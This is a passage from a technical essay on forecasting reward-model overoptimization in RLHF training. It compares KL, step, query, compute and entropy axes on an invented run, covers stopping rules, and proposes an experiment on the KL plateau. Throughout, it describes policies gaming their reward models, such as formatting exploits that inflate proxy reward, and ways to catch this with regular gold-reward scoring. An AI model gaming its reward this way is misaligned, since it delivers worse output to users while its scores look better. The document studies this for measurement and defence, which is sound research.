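| Straight line in steps | −1.02 |
| 2022 law, with d growing linearly | −28.2 |

Fitting a straight line in the logarithm of steps, queries or compute gives the same forecast, 1.02. The choice among these three axes can't change the forecast as long as the recipe stays fixed.

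A logarithmic forecast is the same in steps or compute as long as compute is a power of the step count. The two need not be proportional, so compute per step can grow during a run. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng and colleagues found roughly this relationship even though responses grew longer. In their mathematics run, the fitted AIME 2024 score rose by 7.8 percentage points each time the step count grew by a factor of e (2.72), and by 5.7 points each time GPU-hours grew by the same factor. The ratio of these slopes implies that GPU-hours grew roughly as the 1.4th power of steps. Switching from steps to GPU-hours therefore divides the slope by 1.4 and multiplies the logarithmic distance to the target by 1.4, which leaves the forecast unchanged.

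The variable does matter when a developer scales up by changing the recipe. Suppose the invented run's batch size quadruples after step 1,200. Each later step then makes as many queries as four earlier ones, so by step 10,000 the total equals 1,200 + 4 × 8,800 = 36,400 of the original steps. The log-query forecast is

1.700 − 0.323 × log(36,400/1,200) = 0.60.

If response length doubles instead, queries per step stay the same but compute per step doubles. Total compute then equals that of 1,200 + 2 × 8,800 = 18,800 original steps, and the log-compute forecast is 0.81.

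The table assumes that KL stays at 36 nats after either change, and that entropy keeps its fitted relationship to gold reward.

| Axis and function | Fixed recipe | Batch size × 4 | Response length × 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL, 2022 law | 1.70 | 1.70 | 1.70 |
| Steps, 2022 law with growing d | −28.2 | −28.2 | −28.2 |
| Log steps, straight line | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Log queries, straight line | 1.02 | 0.60 | 1.02 |
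| Log compute, straight line | 1.02 | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Entropy, exponential law | 1.41 or more | 1.41 or more | 1.41 or more |

The log-query forecast of 0.60 depends on a query having the same effect in the larger batch as in the smaller one. That is plausible if gold reward falls because the policy keeps finding new errors in the reward model. If the policy is mainly reinforcing an error it has already found, the log-step forecast of 1.02 may be closer, because the larger batch adds no updates.

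In experiments where rewards came from checking answers rather than from a reward model, Khatri and colleagues kept the total batch size fixed and varied the number of responses per prompt from 8 to 32. Their fitted curves stayed essentially the same, so how a developer divides queries among prompts seems to matter little at moderate batch sizes. Changing the total batch size did alter the curves, so a line fitted before such a change may have the wrong slope afterwards on any axis.

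GPU-hours also depend on how efficiently the hardware runs. Khatri and colleagues switched to a system in which some GPUs generate responses continuously while others update the policy. Training reached a similar ceiling in fewer GPU-hours because the GPUs spent less time idle. If such a change halved the GPU-hours per step in the invented run after step 1,200, the log-GPU-hour forecast would rise from 1.02 to 1.20 even if the policy went through the same updates, an error that counting FLOPs avoids.

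Other changes affect training without showing up clearly on any of these axes. When Khatri and colleagues computed the model's final layer at higher numerical precision, the fitted ceiling on the pass rate rose from 0.52 to 0.61, but a given amount of training still took the same number of steps and queries. A forecaster would have to know about the change and fit a new curve.

### Fitting close to the peak

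The forecast of 1.02 also depends on starting the line at step 900. Gold reward is nearly flat around its peak, with values of 1.78, 1.79 and 1.78 at steps 800, 900 and 1,000. Moving the starting point among these steps therefore barely changes the measured fall, but it greatly changes the logarithmic distance over which the fall occurs. The table keeps step 1,200 as the second point.

| First point on the line | Forecast for step 10,000 |
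|---|---|
| Step 600 | 1.76 |
| Step 800 | 1.27 |
| Step 900 | 1.02 |
| Step 1,000 | 0.75 |
| Step 1,100 | 0.49 |

The line through step 600 even slopes slightly upward, because gold reward was lower there than at step 1,200. At the other extreme, a line with the curve's exact slope at step 1,200 gives a forecast of 0.22. Moving the first point from step 900 to step 1,100 lowers the forecast by 0.53, which is a larger drop than quadrupling the batch size causes on the query axis. No choice of first point is obviously correct, because later points reflect the decline better but leave less data for estimating its slope.

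Measurement noise adds to the problem. The forecast from steps 900 and 1,200 can be written as

8.37 × R(1,200) − 7.37 × R(900),

so errors in the two measurements grow about seven- or eightfold. Suppose the developer scores 2,500 independent responses at each step, and their gold rewards have a standard deviation of 1. Each average then has a standard error of 0.02, and the forecast has one of 0.22. Reducing that to 0.05 would take about 50,000 responses per step.

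The entropy forecast is less sensitive to this noise. The same errors give a standard error of 0.10 for the gold reward at zero entropy. But the forecast also depends on how much entropy fell between the two steps. If entropy had fallen only to 0.45 nats, with the same gold rewards, the forecast gold reward at zero entropy would be 1.04.

Noise affects the 2022 law with growing d differently. When the law is fitted to the same two steps, its forecast for step 10,000 has a standard error of about 2, so the forecast would almost always fall far below the floor. Collecting more gold scores would make the forecast more precise but no more accurate, because the error comes from the assumption about d.

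Forecasting gold reward at step 10,000 is risky simply because that step is 8.3 times as far into the run as the last measurement. Cheng and colleagues tested their fits up to just under twice the compute used for fitting. Khatri and colleagues usually fitted their curves to the first half of the target budget, and their test on Llama 4 Scout extrapolated from 16,000 to 45,000 GPU-hours, a factor of 2.8. Both groups were also extending curves that generally rose. To follow Khatri and colleagues' usual practice, the developer would measure gold reward until about step 5,000 before forecasting step 10,000.

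For best-of-n, the 2022 law has been tested over an even shorter distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then checked it up to n = 60,000, which increased d by only about 30%, from 2.4 to 3.2. The growing-d forecast for the invented run extends d from 6 to 50.

### Deciding when to stop

If the developer cares only about gold reward and has saved the policy from step 900, none of the forecasts in the main table justifies training further. In all of them, gold reward at step 10,000 is below 1.79 unless entropy rises again. Stopping late would waste compute, but the developer would still have the best policy. With a constant recipe, the last 8,800 steps would use 88% of the run's compute, and under the KL forecast they would not change gold reward.

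The forecasts become more important when the developer has another reason to continue. A frontier-scale run might train on coding problems with checkable answers at the same time, and those scores might still be improving. Suppose the developer will accept a gold reward as low as 1.50 in exchange:

| Forecast | When gold reward reaches 1.50 |
|---|---|
| KL flat at 36 nats, 2022 law | Never |
| 2022 law with growing d | Step 1,460 |
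| Log steps, fixed recipe | Step 2,230 |
| Log queries, batch size × 4 | Step 1,460 |
| Log compute, response length × 2 | Step 1,710 |
| Exponential entropy law | When entropy reaches 0.14 nats |

The law with growing d and the log-query line differ by almost 29 at step 10,000, yet they give the same stopping point. Most of these forecasts stay close together for the first few hundred steps after the last measurement, so a developer who can collect new gold scores every few hundred steps can use a much less reliable law than one who must commit to all 10,000 steps in advance. This doesn't apply to the KL forecast, which never gives a stopping point, even if gold reward is falling.

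The preference-data limit proved by Aouad and colleagues can be used to set a KL budget without extrapolating a gold-reward curve. In the earlier example, with 300,000 comparisons and a 1% chance that a response suits a given prompt, the budget was 8.7 nats. The invented run reaches that budget at step 590, with a gold reward of 1.67. Raising the chance to 10% would move the stop only to step 660, with a gold reward of 1.73. Both stops come before the peak. However, the budget may be too strict for reinforcement learning, because Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization.

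A developer may also want to use the invented run as a pilot for a much larger one. Suppose the larger run has four times the batch size, twice the response length and ten times as many policy parameters, with a reward model small enough to ignore. Carrying over the location of the peak gives very different instructions:

- On the KL axis, stop at 20 nats, whenever that happens.
- On the step axis, stop at step 900.
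- On the query axis, stop at step 225.
- On the compute axis, stop at step 11, because each step now uses 80 times the compute.
- On the entropy axis, stop at 0.5 nats per token.

Stopping at step 11 is unreasonable because the policy would hardly have changed, so equal compute is a poor way to predict the peak for a policy of such a different size. Steps and queries give more sensible forecasts here, but they aren't reliable either. Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy took more steps to reach its peak, while Raychev and colleagues found the opposite in their creative-writing runs. With a 4-billion-parameter reward model that reasoned before giving its verdict, the gold rating peaked around step 320 for a 4-billion-parameter policy and around step 130 for an 8-billion-parameter policy.

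Every step in those runs used the same number of prompts and responses, so the larger policy peaked after 41% as many steps and queries as the smaller one. If response lengths were similar, it had used between 41% and 81% as much compute at its peak. The exact figure depends on how much of the compute went to the reward model, which used about the same amount per step in both runs. Raychev and colleagues suggest that larger policies may exploit a reward model's weaknesses sooner, but say they cannot identify the cause from their data.

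Missing the peak also did more harm than in the invented run. The 4-billion-parameter policy's gold rating fell from a peak of 803 Elo points to 501 by step 460. On the standard Elo scale, the gold judge would prefer the peak policy's story to the later one's about 85% of the time. By then, a policy trained with an off-the-shelf reward model was rated higher, at 542, although its peak was lower. A developer comparing the two reward models only at step 460 would have chosen the one with the lower peak.

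The KL rule has the best direct evidence of transferring between policy sizes, because both policies tested by Gao and colleagues peaked at nearly the same KL. But *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* reports a counterexample from runs that used an entropy bonus instead of a KL penalty. In Pythia policies with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters, KL grew roughly linearly without an immediate collapse, but the 2.8-billion-parameter policy was severely overoptimized at similar KL values. A frontier-scale run that stopped at the pilot's 20 nats could therefore stop too late.

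## Testing which axis predicts held-out results

Finding out which forecast is correct requires real runs rather than the invented one. One test is whether runs with different settings fall on a single gold-reward curve when plotted against a given axis. Another is whether a curve fitted to early measurements predicts later ones. Existing results from both tests mostly concern KL divergence, and they provide little evidence about forecasts made after it has leveled off.

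### What a usable axis must do

An axis needs four properties. It should keep increasing, so that every stage of training has its own value. Before the run, a forecaster should know the axis's value at the step of interest. Developers should be able to measure it reliably. Runs with different settings should lie on one curve when plotted against it, because otherwise every new run needs its own fit.

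| Axis | Keeps increasing | Known before the run | Measurable |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | Not on a plateau | Only if the developer sets a target | Yes, from samples |
| Steps | Yes | Yes | Yes, once "step" has a definition |
| Compute | Yes | Roughly, since response lengths change | Yes |
| Queries | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Entropy | No | No | Yes, on fixed prompts |
| Proxy reward | Usually | No | Yes, after rescaling |

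Gao and colleagues suggest proxy reward as another measure of optimization because training optimizes it directly, so the table includes it. Steps, compute and queries do best on the first three properties, so the choice among them depends on the fourth.

KL is harder to measure than it looks. *Better Call Reward* (2026), which covers GRPO training for legal reasoning, reports a KL of 0.00093 at step 15 and 0.00725 at step 45. Over those 30 steps, accuracy on 84 held-out examples fell from 50% to 33%, which is more than the reported KL should allow. Accuracy lies between 0 and 1, so by the earlier limit of √(KL/2) it can differ from the reference policy's by at most 0.02 at step 15 and 0.06 at step 45. The two checkpoints should therefore be within 0.08 of each other, but the measured fall was 0.17. This mismatch makes the figures poor evidence that quality collapsed while KL barely moved.

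The most likely explanation for the excess is that the logged KL is an average over tokens. With 200 tokens per response, 0.00725 nats per token would be 1.45 nats per response, which allows a far larger fall. Noise in such a small sample could also explain some of the excess, and the KL values come from training batches, not from the held-out examples.

### Do different runs share one curve?

Researchers check the fourth property with a curve-collapse test. They vary the learning rate, batch size, KL penalty and model size, plot gold reward from all the runs against each candidate axis, and measure the remaining spread.

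Suppose a copy of the invented run has twice the learning rate, so d grows by 1 every 100 steps instead of every 200. At step 300, the gold rewards are 1.26 in the original and 1.68 in the copy. At step 600, they are 1.68 and 1.70, although the original is still improving and the copy is past its peak. The test therefore has to compare whole curves rather than rewards at a single step. The two curves coincide when plotted against KL or against the sum of the learning rates so far.

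A simple score for each axis is the variance in gold reward among runs at the same axis value, divided by the total variance in gold reward. Without the division, runs in which gold reward hardly changes would seem to fall on a single curve on any axis. Repeating each setting with several random seeds shows how much of the spread is noise. If KL is flat, all the later measurements in a run have the same KL value, so any change in gold reward over time also counts as spread on the KL axis.

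In Gao and colleagues' experiments, KL passed this test when only the penalty varied but failed when they compared PPO with best-of-n.

Plotting gold reward against proxy reward brought the two methods' curves closer together, but some difference remained. Reinforcement learning needed more proxy reward at first to reach the same gold reward, but it peaked higher. Proxy reward does worse than KL on the penalty test, so neither variable handled both comparisons. The penalty raised proxy reward at a given KL without raising gold reward.

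A more recent comparison of methods at equal KL comes from Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They trained policies with 1 to 2 billion parameters from the Qwen and Llama families against proxies from both families. Their "capture index" is 1 minus the gold gain divided by the proxy gain, so a proxy gain of 2 and a gold gain of 1.2 give 0.4. At 4 nats they found:

| Policy and proxy | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
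|---|---|---|
| Qwen policy, Qwen proxy | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Qwen policy, Llama proxy | 0.28 | −0.14 |
| Llama policy, Qwen proxy | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| Llama policy, Llama proxy | 0.34 | 0.17 |

The negative value means that gold reward rose by more than proxy reward. In every row but the third, the best-of-n value is outside the 95% interval for reinforcement learning, though only barely in the first row. Reinforcement learning had the lower index in three pairings and the higher one in the fourth, so no single conversion factor between the methods' KL values would make their indices match.

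KL's record as a predictor of overoptimization is also mixed across model sizes. In the 2022 experiments, gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both policy sizes. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found a stronger effect of size in direct alignment methods, which train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Under the same penalties, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy reached a much higher KL than larger ones and began to overoptimize almost immediately, while a 6.9-billion-parameter policy was less prone to overoptimization.

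In a related test, the step at which a model collapsed under one training setting did not predict when it would collapse under another. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) records when each of seven models collapses if trained with rewards computed without correct answers. Smaller mini-batches or more responses per prompt could make a model collapse earlier, but the order in which the models collapsed stayed fairly stable. A short pilot might therefore show which of two models will fail first, even if it can't predict when.

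### Comparing weights, selection and prompts

Comparing methods gets harder when one of them has no training steps. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways to exploit a flawed score: updating a model's weights, selecting among its outputs, and rewriting its prompt. Each method has its own budget, such as training compute, samples per input or permitted edits. Wahi indexes optimization pressure by step within a run and uses average KL from the starting policy to compare methods.

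Wahi describes an example in which ranking two policies by KL gives the wrong order. Three outputs are equally likely at the start and equally good, but the proxy overrates the second, scoring it 1 and the others 0. A policy that shifts probability away from the second output, to 0.70, 0.15 and 0.15, is 0.280 nats from the start, and its proxy reward exceeds its true reward by only 0.15. A policy that shifts probability toward the second output, to 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, is only 0.013 nats from the start, but its excess is 0.40.

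Another of Wahi's examples has five outputs and allows an exact collapse test. It includes best-of-n, the optimal policy under a KL penalty, and a restricted family of policies that stands in for prompt editing. The table shows each method at a proxy reward of about 0.79, and its values follow from the probabilities and rewards Wahi lists.

| Method | KL (nats) | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
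| Best-of-n, n = 9 | 1.21 | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| KL-penalized optimum | 1.21 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Stand-in for prompt editing | 1.22 | 0.79 | 0.60 |

The first two methods nearly agree, but the third has a lower true reward at the same KL and proxy reward, so those two variables are not enough to predict true reward across all three methods. This is a toy calculation, and the paper reports no new experiments with language models, so it does not show how large the difference would be in practice.

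### Do early fits predict later data?

The strictest published test of a gold-reward forecast is Gao and colleagues' best-of-n check at n = 60,000, because they collected the data beyond n = 1,000 only after choosing the formula. The formula predicted the new measurements well as nominal KL rose from 6 nats at n = 1,000 to 10 nats at n = 60,000.

Their test for reinforcement learning was weaker because they had already seen the higher-KL measurements when they chose the formula. They fitted α and β to low-KL data and compared the curve with those measurements. The test still gave evidence against the log(1 + d) version of the law. They also tried d(α − βd^γ), which adds the coefficient γ, and the best fits had a small γ. For small γ, d^γ is close to 1 + γ log d, so this curve is nearly the same as the logarithmic one.

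Rafailov and colleagues tested the reinforcement-learning law on three direct alignment methods, with seven penalty strengths and three model sizes. In place of gold reward, they used the share of summaries that GPT-4 preferred to a reference summary. The law had half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d (√KL), which is the form of the best-of-n formula, did about as well as the law. This supports using √KL instead of KL but does not favor log d over d. They also compared fits to data already collected, so they did not test forecasts.

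Aouad and colleagues compared rival curves as functions of the amount of preference data rather than progress through a training run. The ScaleRL compute forecast covered the second half of a long training run, but that run didn't use a learned reward model.

None of these tests fitted a curve up to a KL plateau and then scored its forecast of gold reward on the plateau. In best-of-n, the nominal KL always grows with n. In Rafailov and colleagues' runs with weak penalties, KL was still rising as quality fell, usually after the first quarter of the data. The closest evidence comes from the penalized PPO runs of 2022, where gold reward leveled off along with KL. This supports forecasting no change in gold reward on the plateau, but those runs were not designed to test much longer training.

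Wang and colleagues also found that gold reward leveled off while proxy reward kept rising. In one of their 600-step runs, gold reward peaked at step 370 and had no statistically significant decline afterwards. They attribute this to the KL penalty. KL reached 112 to 261 nats by the end of their main runs, so these results do not show what happens when KL stays fixed for thousands of steps.

### An experiment on the plateau

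The training recipe has to change after KL levels off for held-out results to show which axis predicts best. While the recipe is constant, steps, queries and compute give the same log-linear forecast, so holding out the end of an ordinary run would not be enough to choose among them.

One way to test the axes is to train a policy until KL stops growing, save the policy and the optimizer's state, and continue training from there under several settings. The runs all start with the same KL, entropy and gold reward, so later differences come from the settings or from noise.

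Wang and colleagues' setup, with 64 prompts per step and eight responses to each, is a practical starting point. Their Qwen policies had passed 110 nats by step 600, so an adaptive penalty that holds KL at 50 nats should flatten the curve before then. The branches could start at step 1,200 and run for another 5,000 steps. A weak proxy would make changes in gold reward easier to detect. In best-of-n with n = 64, the average capture index was 0.42 for proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons and 0.17 for those trained on 80,000.

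Suppose gold reward falls by 0.1 in the first 1,000 steps of the unchanged branch. If an axis is right, every branch should lose 0.1 after moving the same distance along it. The table shows how many steps that would take, counting one round of generation as a step and assuming the reward model is as large as the policy.

| Branch | If steps are right | If queries are right | If compute is right |
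|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Four times as many prompts per step | 1,000 | 250 | 250 |
| Two update passes on each batch | 1,000 | 1,000 | 625 |
| Half the learning rate | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

If the last branch instead takes about 2,000 steps, the sum of the learning rates is a better axis than any of the three. A fifth branch would use an entropy bonus to hold entropy at its checkpoint value. Entropy would be the best axis if gold reward stopped changing in that branch and the gold reward curves of the other four coincided when plotted against entropy.

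If KL determines gold reward, gold reward should not change in any branch, so a fall of 0.1 in the unchanged branch would count against the KL axis. KL would be the best predictor if gold reward stayed level in every branch. Repeating the experiment at 20 nats would show whether gold reward also settles at the value predicted by the earlier KL curve. Another repeat should use a fixed penalty coefficient large enough to flatten KL, because Kwa and colleagues expect gold reward to behave differently under a cap than under a penalty.

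Testing the effect of model size requires a separate run, since a larger policy can't start from the same checkpoint. For a policy five times as large, with the same reward model and KL target, a fall of 0.1 should take about 240 steps on the plateau if compute is the right axis, and 1,000 steps if the right axis is steps or queries.

The experiment has to detect small changes. In Wang and colleagues' main runs, gold reward ended between 0 and 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. Scoring five responses to each of 500 fixed prompts gives a standard error of about 0.02 if gold reward varies by one standard deviation among responses to the same prompt. Subtracting the final score from the highest one would exaggerate the decline, because the highest score is partly luck. In Wang and colleagues' simulations with no true decline, this method gave an average decline of 0.09, and smoothing the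 curve first reduced that to 0.02.

Evaluating every 50 steps would be enough on the plateau, but evaluations should be more frequent at the start of the run. In Wang and colleagues' pilot, KL passed 4 nats before the first evaluation, so they changed the interval to 10 steps. Each evaluation should record proxy reward, entropy, and KL to the original model summed over whole responses. The researchers should also keep the checkpoints. Wang and colleagues kept only the last one from each run, so when they later tested for fabricated facts, they could compare only the beginning and end of training.

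To score the forecasts, the researchers would fit the same few functions on every axis, using data from before the branches and the first 1,000 steps of the unchanged branch. They would then predict the rest of that branch and all of the others. They should compare each forecast's error with the error from assuming no change, which is the KL-based forecast on a plateau. With several axes and functions to choose from, some combination will probably do well by chance, so the researchers should finalize their choices before training starts. Wang and colleagues fixed their main analyses this way and logged later changes along with what they had seen by then.

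Their 600-step runs took 7.4 to 8.8 hours on four A100 GPUs. At that rate, the shared start and five branches would take roughly 7,000 GPU-hours for three seeds, not counting the larger policy or the repeats.

### When a new exploit breaks the curve

Even the best axis from this experiment could fail in a later run. A policy might discover an exploit that it never tried while the forecaster was collecting data, and gold reward could then fall abruptly. Gao and colleagues similarly advise caution in extrapolating their laws, because deliberate manipulation of the reward model might cause sudden changes that break the trends. An experiment on small policies would not rule out such changes.

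Wang and colleagues' results show that a policy's exploits can change substantially during a run. They removed formatting from responses and rescored them to measure how much of the growth in the gap between proxy and gold reward came from formatting. For the Qwen policy and Qwen proxy, formatting accounted for −20% of that growth at step 100 and 35% at step 600. Anyone studying only the first 100 steps would have missed what became a major exploit. Average gold reward still leveled off rather than collapsing, so a new exploit does not always disrupt the overall reward curve.

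The best protection is to measure gold reward regularly during training. With an evaluation every 50 steps, a developer who sees a sharp fall can return to the previous checkpoint and lose little work. The forecast then only has to hold until the next evaluation. Regular measurement doesn't help with decisions made before the run, such as how much compute to reserve, and it can miss rare failures. An exploit that appears in 1% of responses and lowers their gold reward by three standard deviations lowers the average by only 0.03 standard deviations, which is hard to distinguish from noise when the standard error is 0.02. Scoring some of the training responses as well gives more chances to catch the exploit. Wang and colleagues scored 10% of their training responses, or about 50 per step.

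The gold score can also stop being a fair measure once developers optimize against it. In some of their runs, Wang and colleagues replaced the proxy reward with the gold reward on randomly chosen responses and penalized large gaps between the two. They varied how often they checked but kept the expected penalty constant. Checking 20% of responses produced a policy that beat the starting policy in 71.4% of comparisons, against 67.2% when they checked 2% and 66.6% with no checks. They used separate judge models for these comparisons because the gold reward was part of training. Choosing checkpoints by gold reward causes a milder version of this problem, so the final policy needs a test on prompts not used for monitoring, preferably with a different judge.
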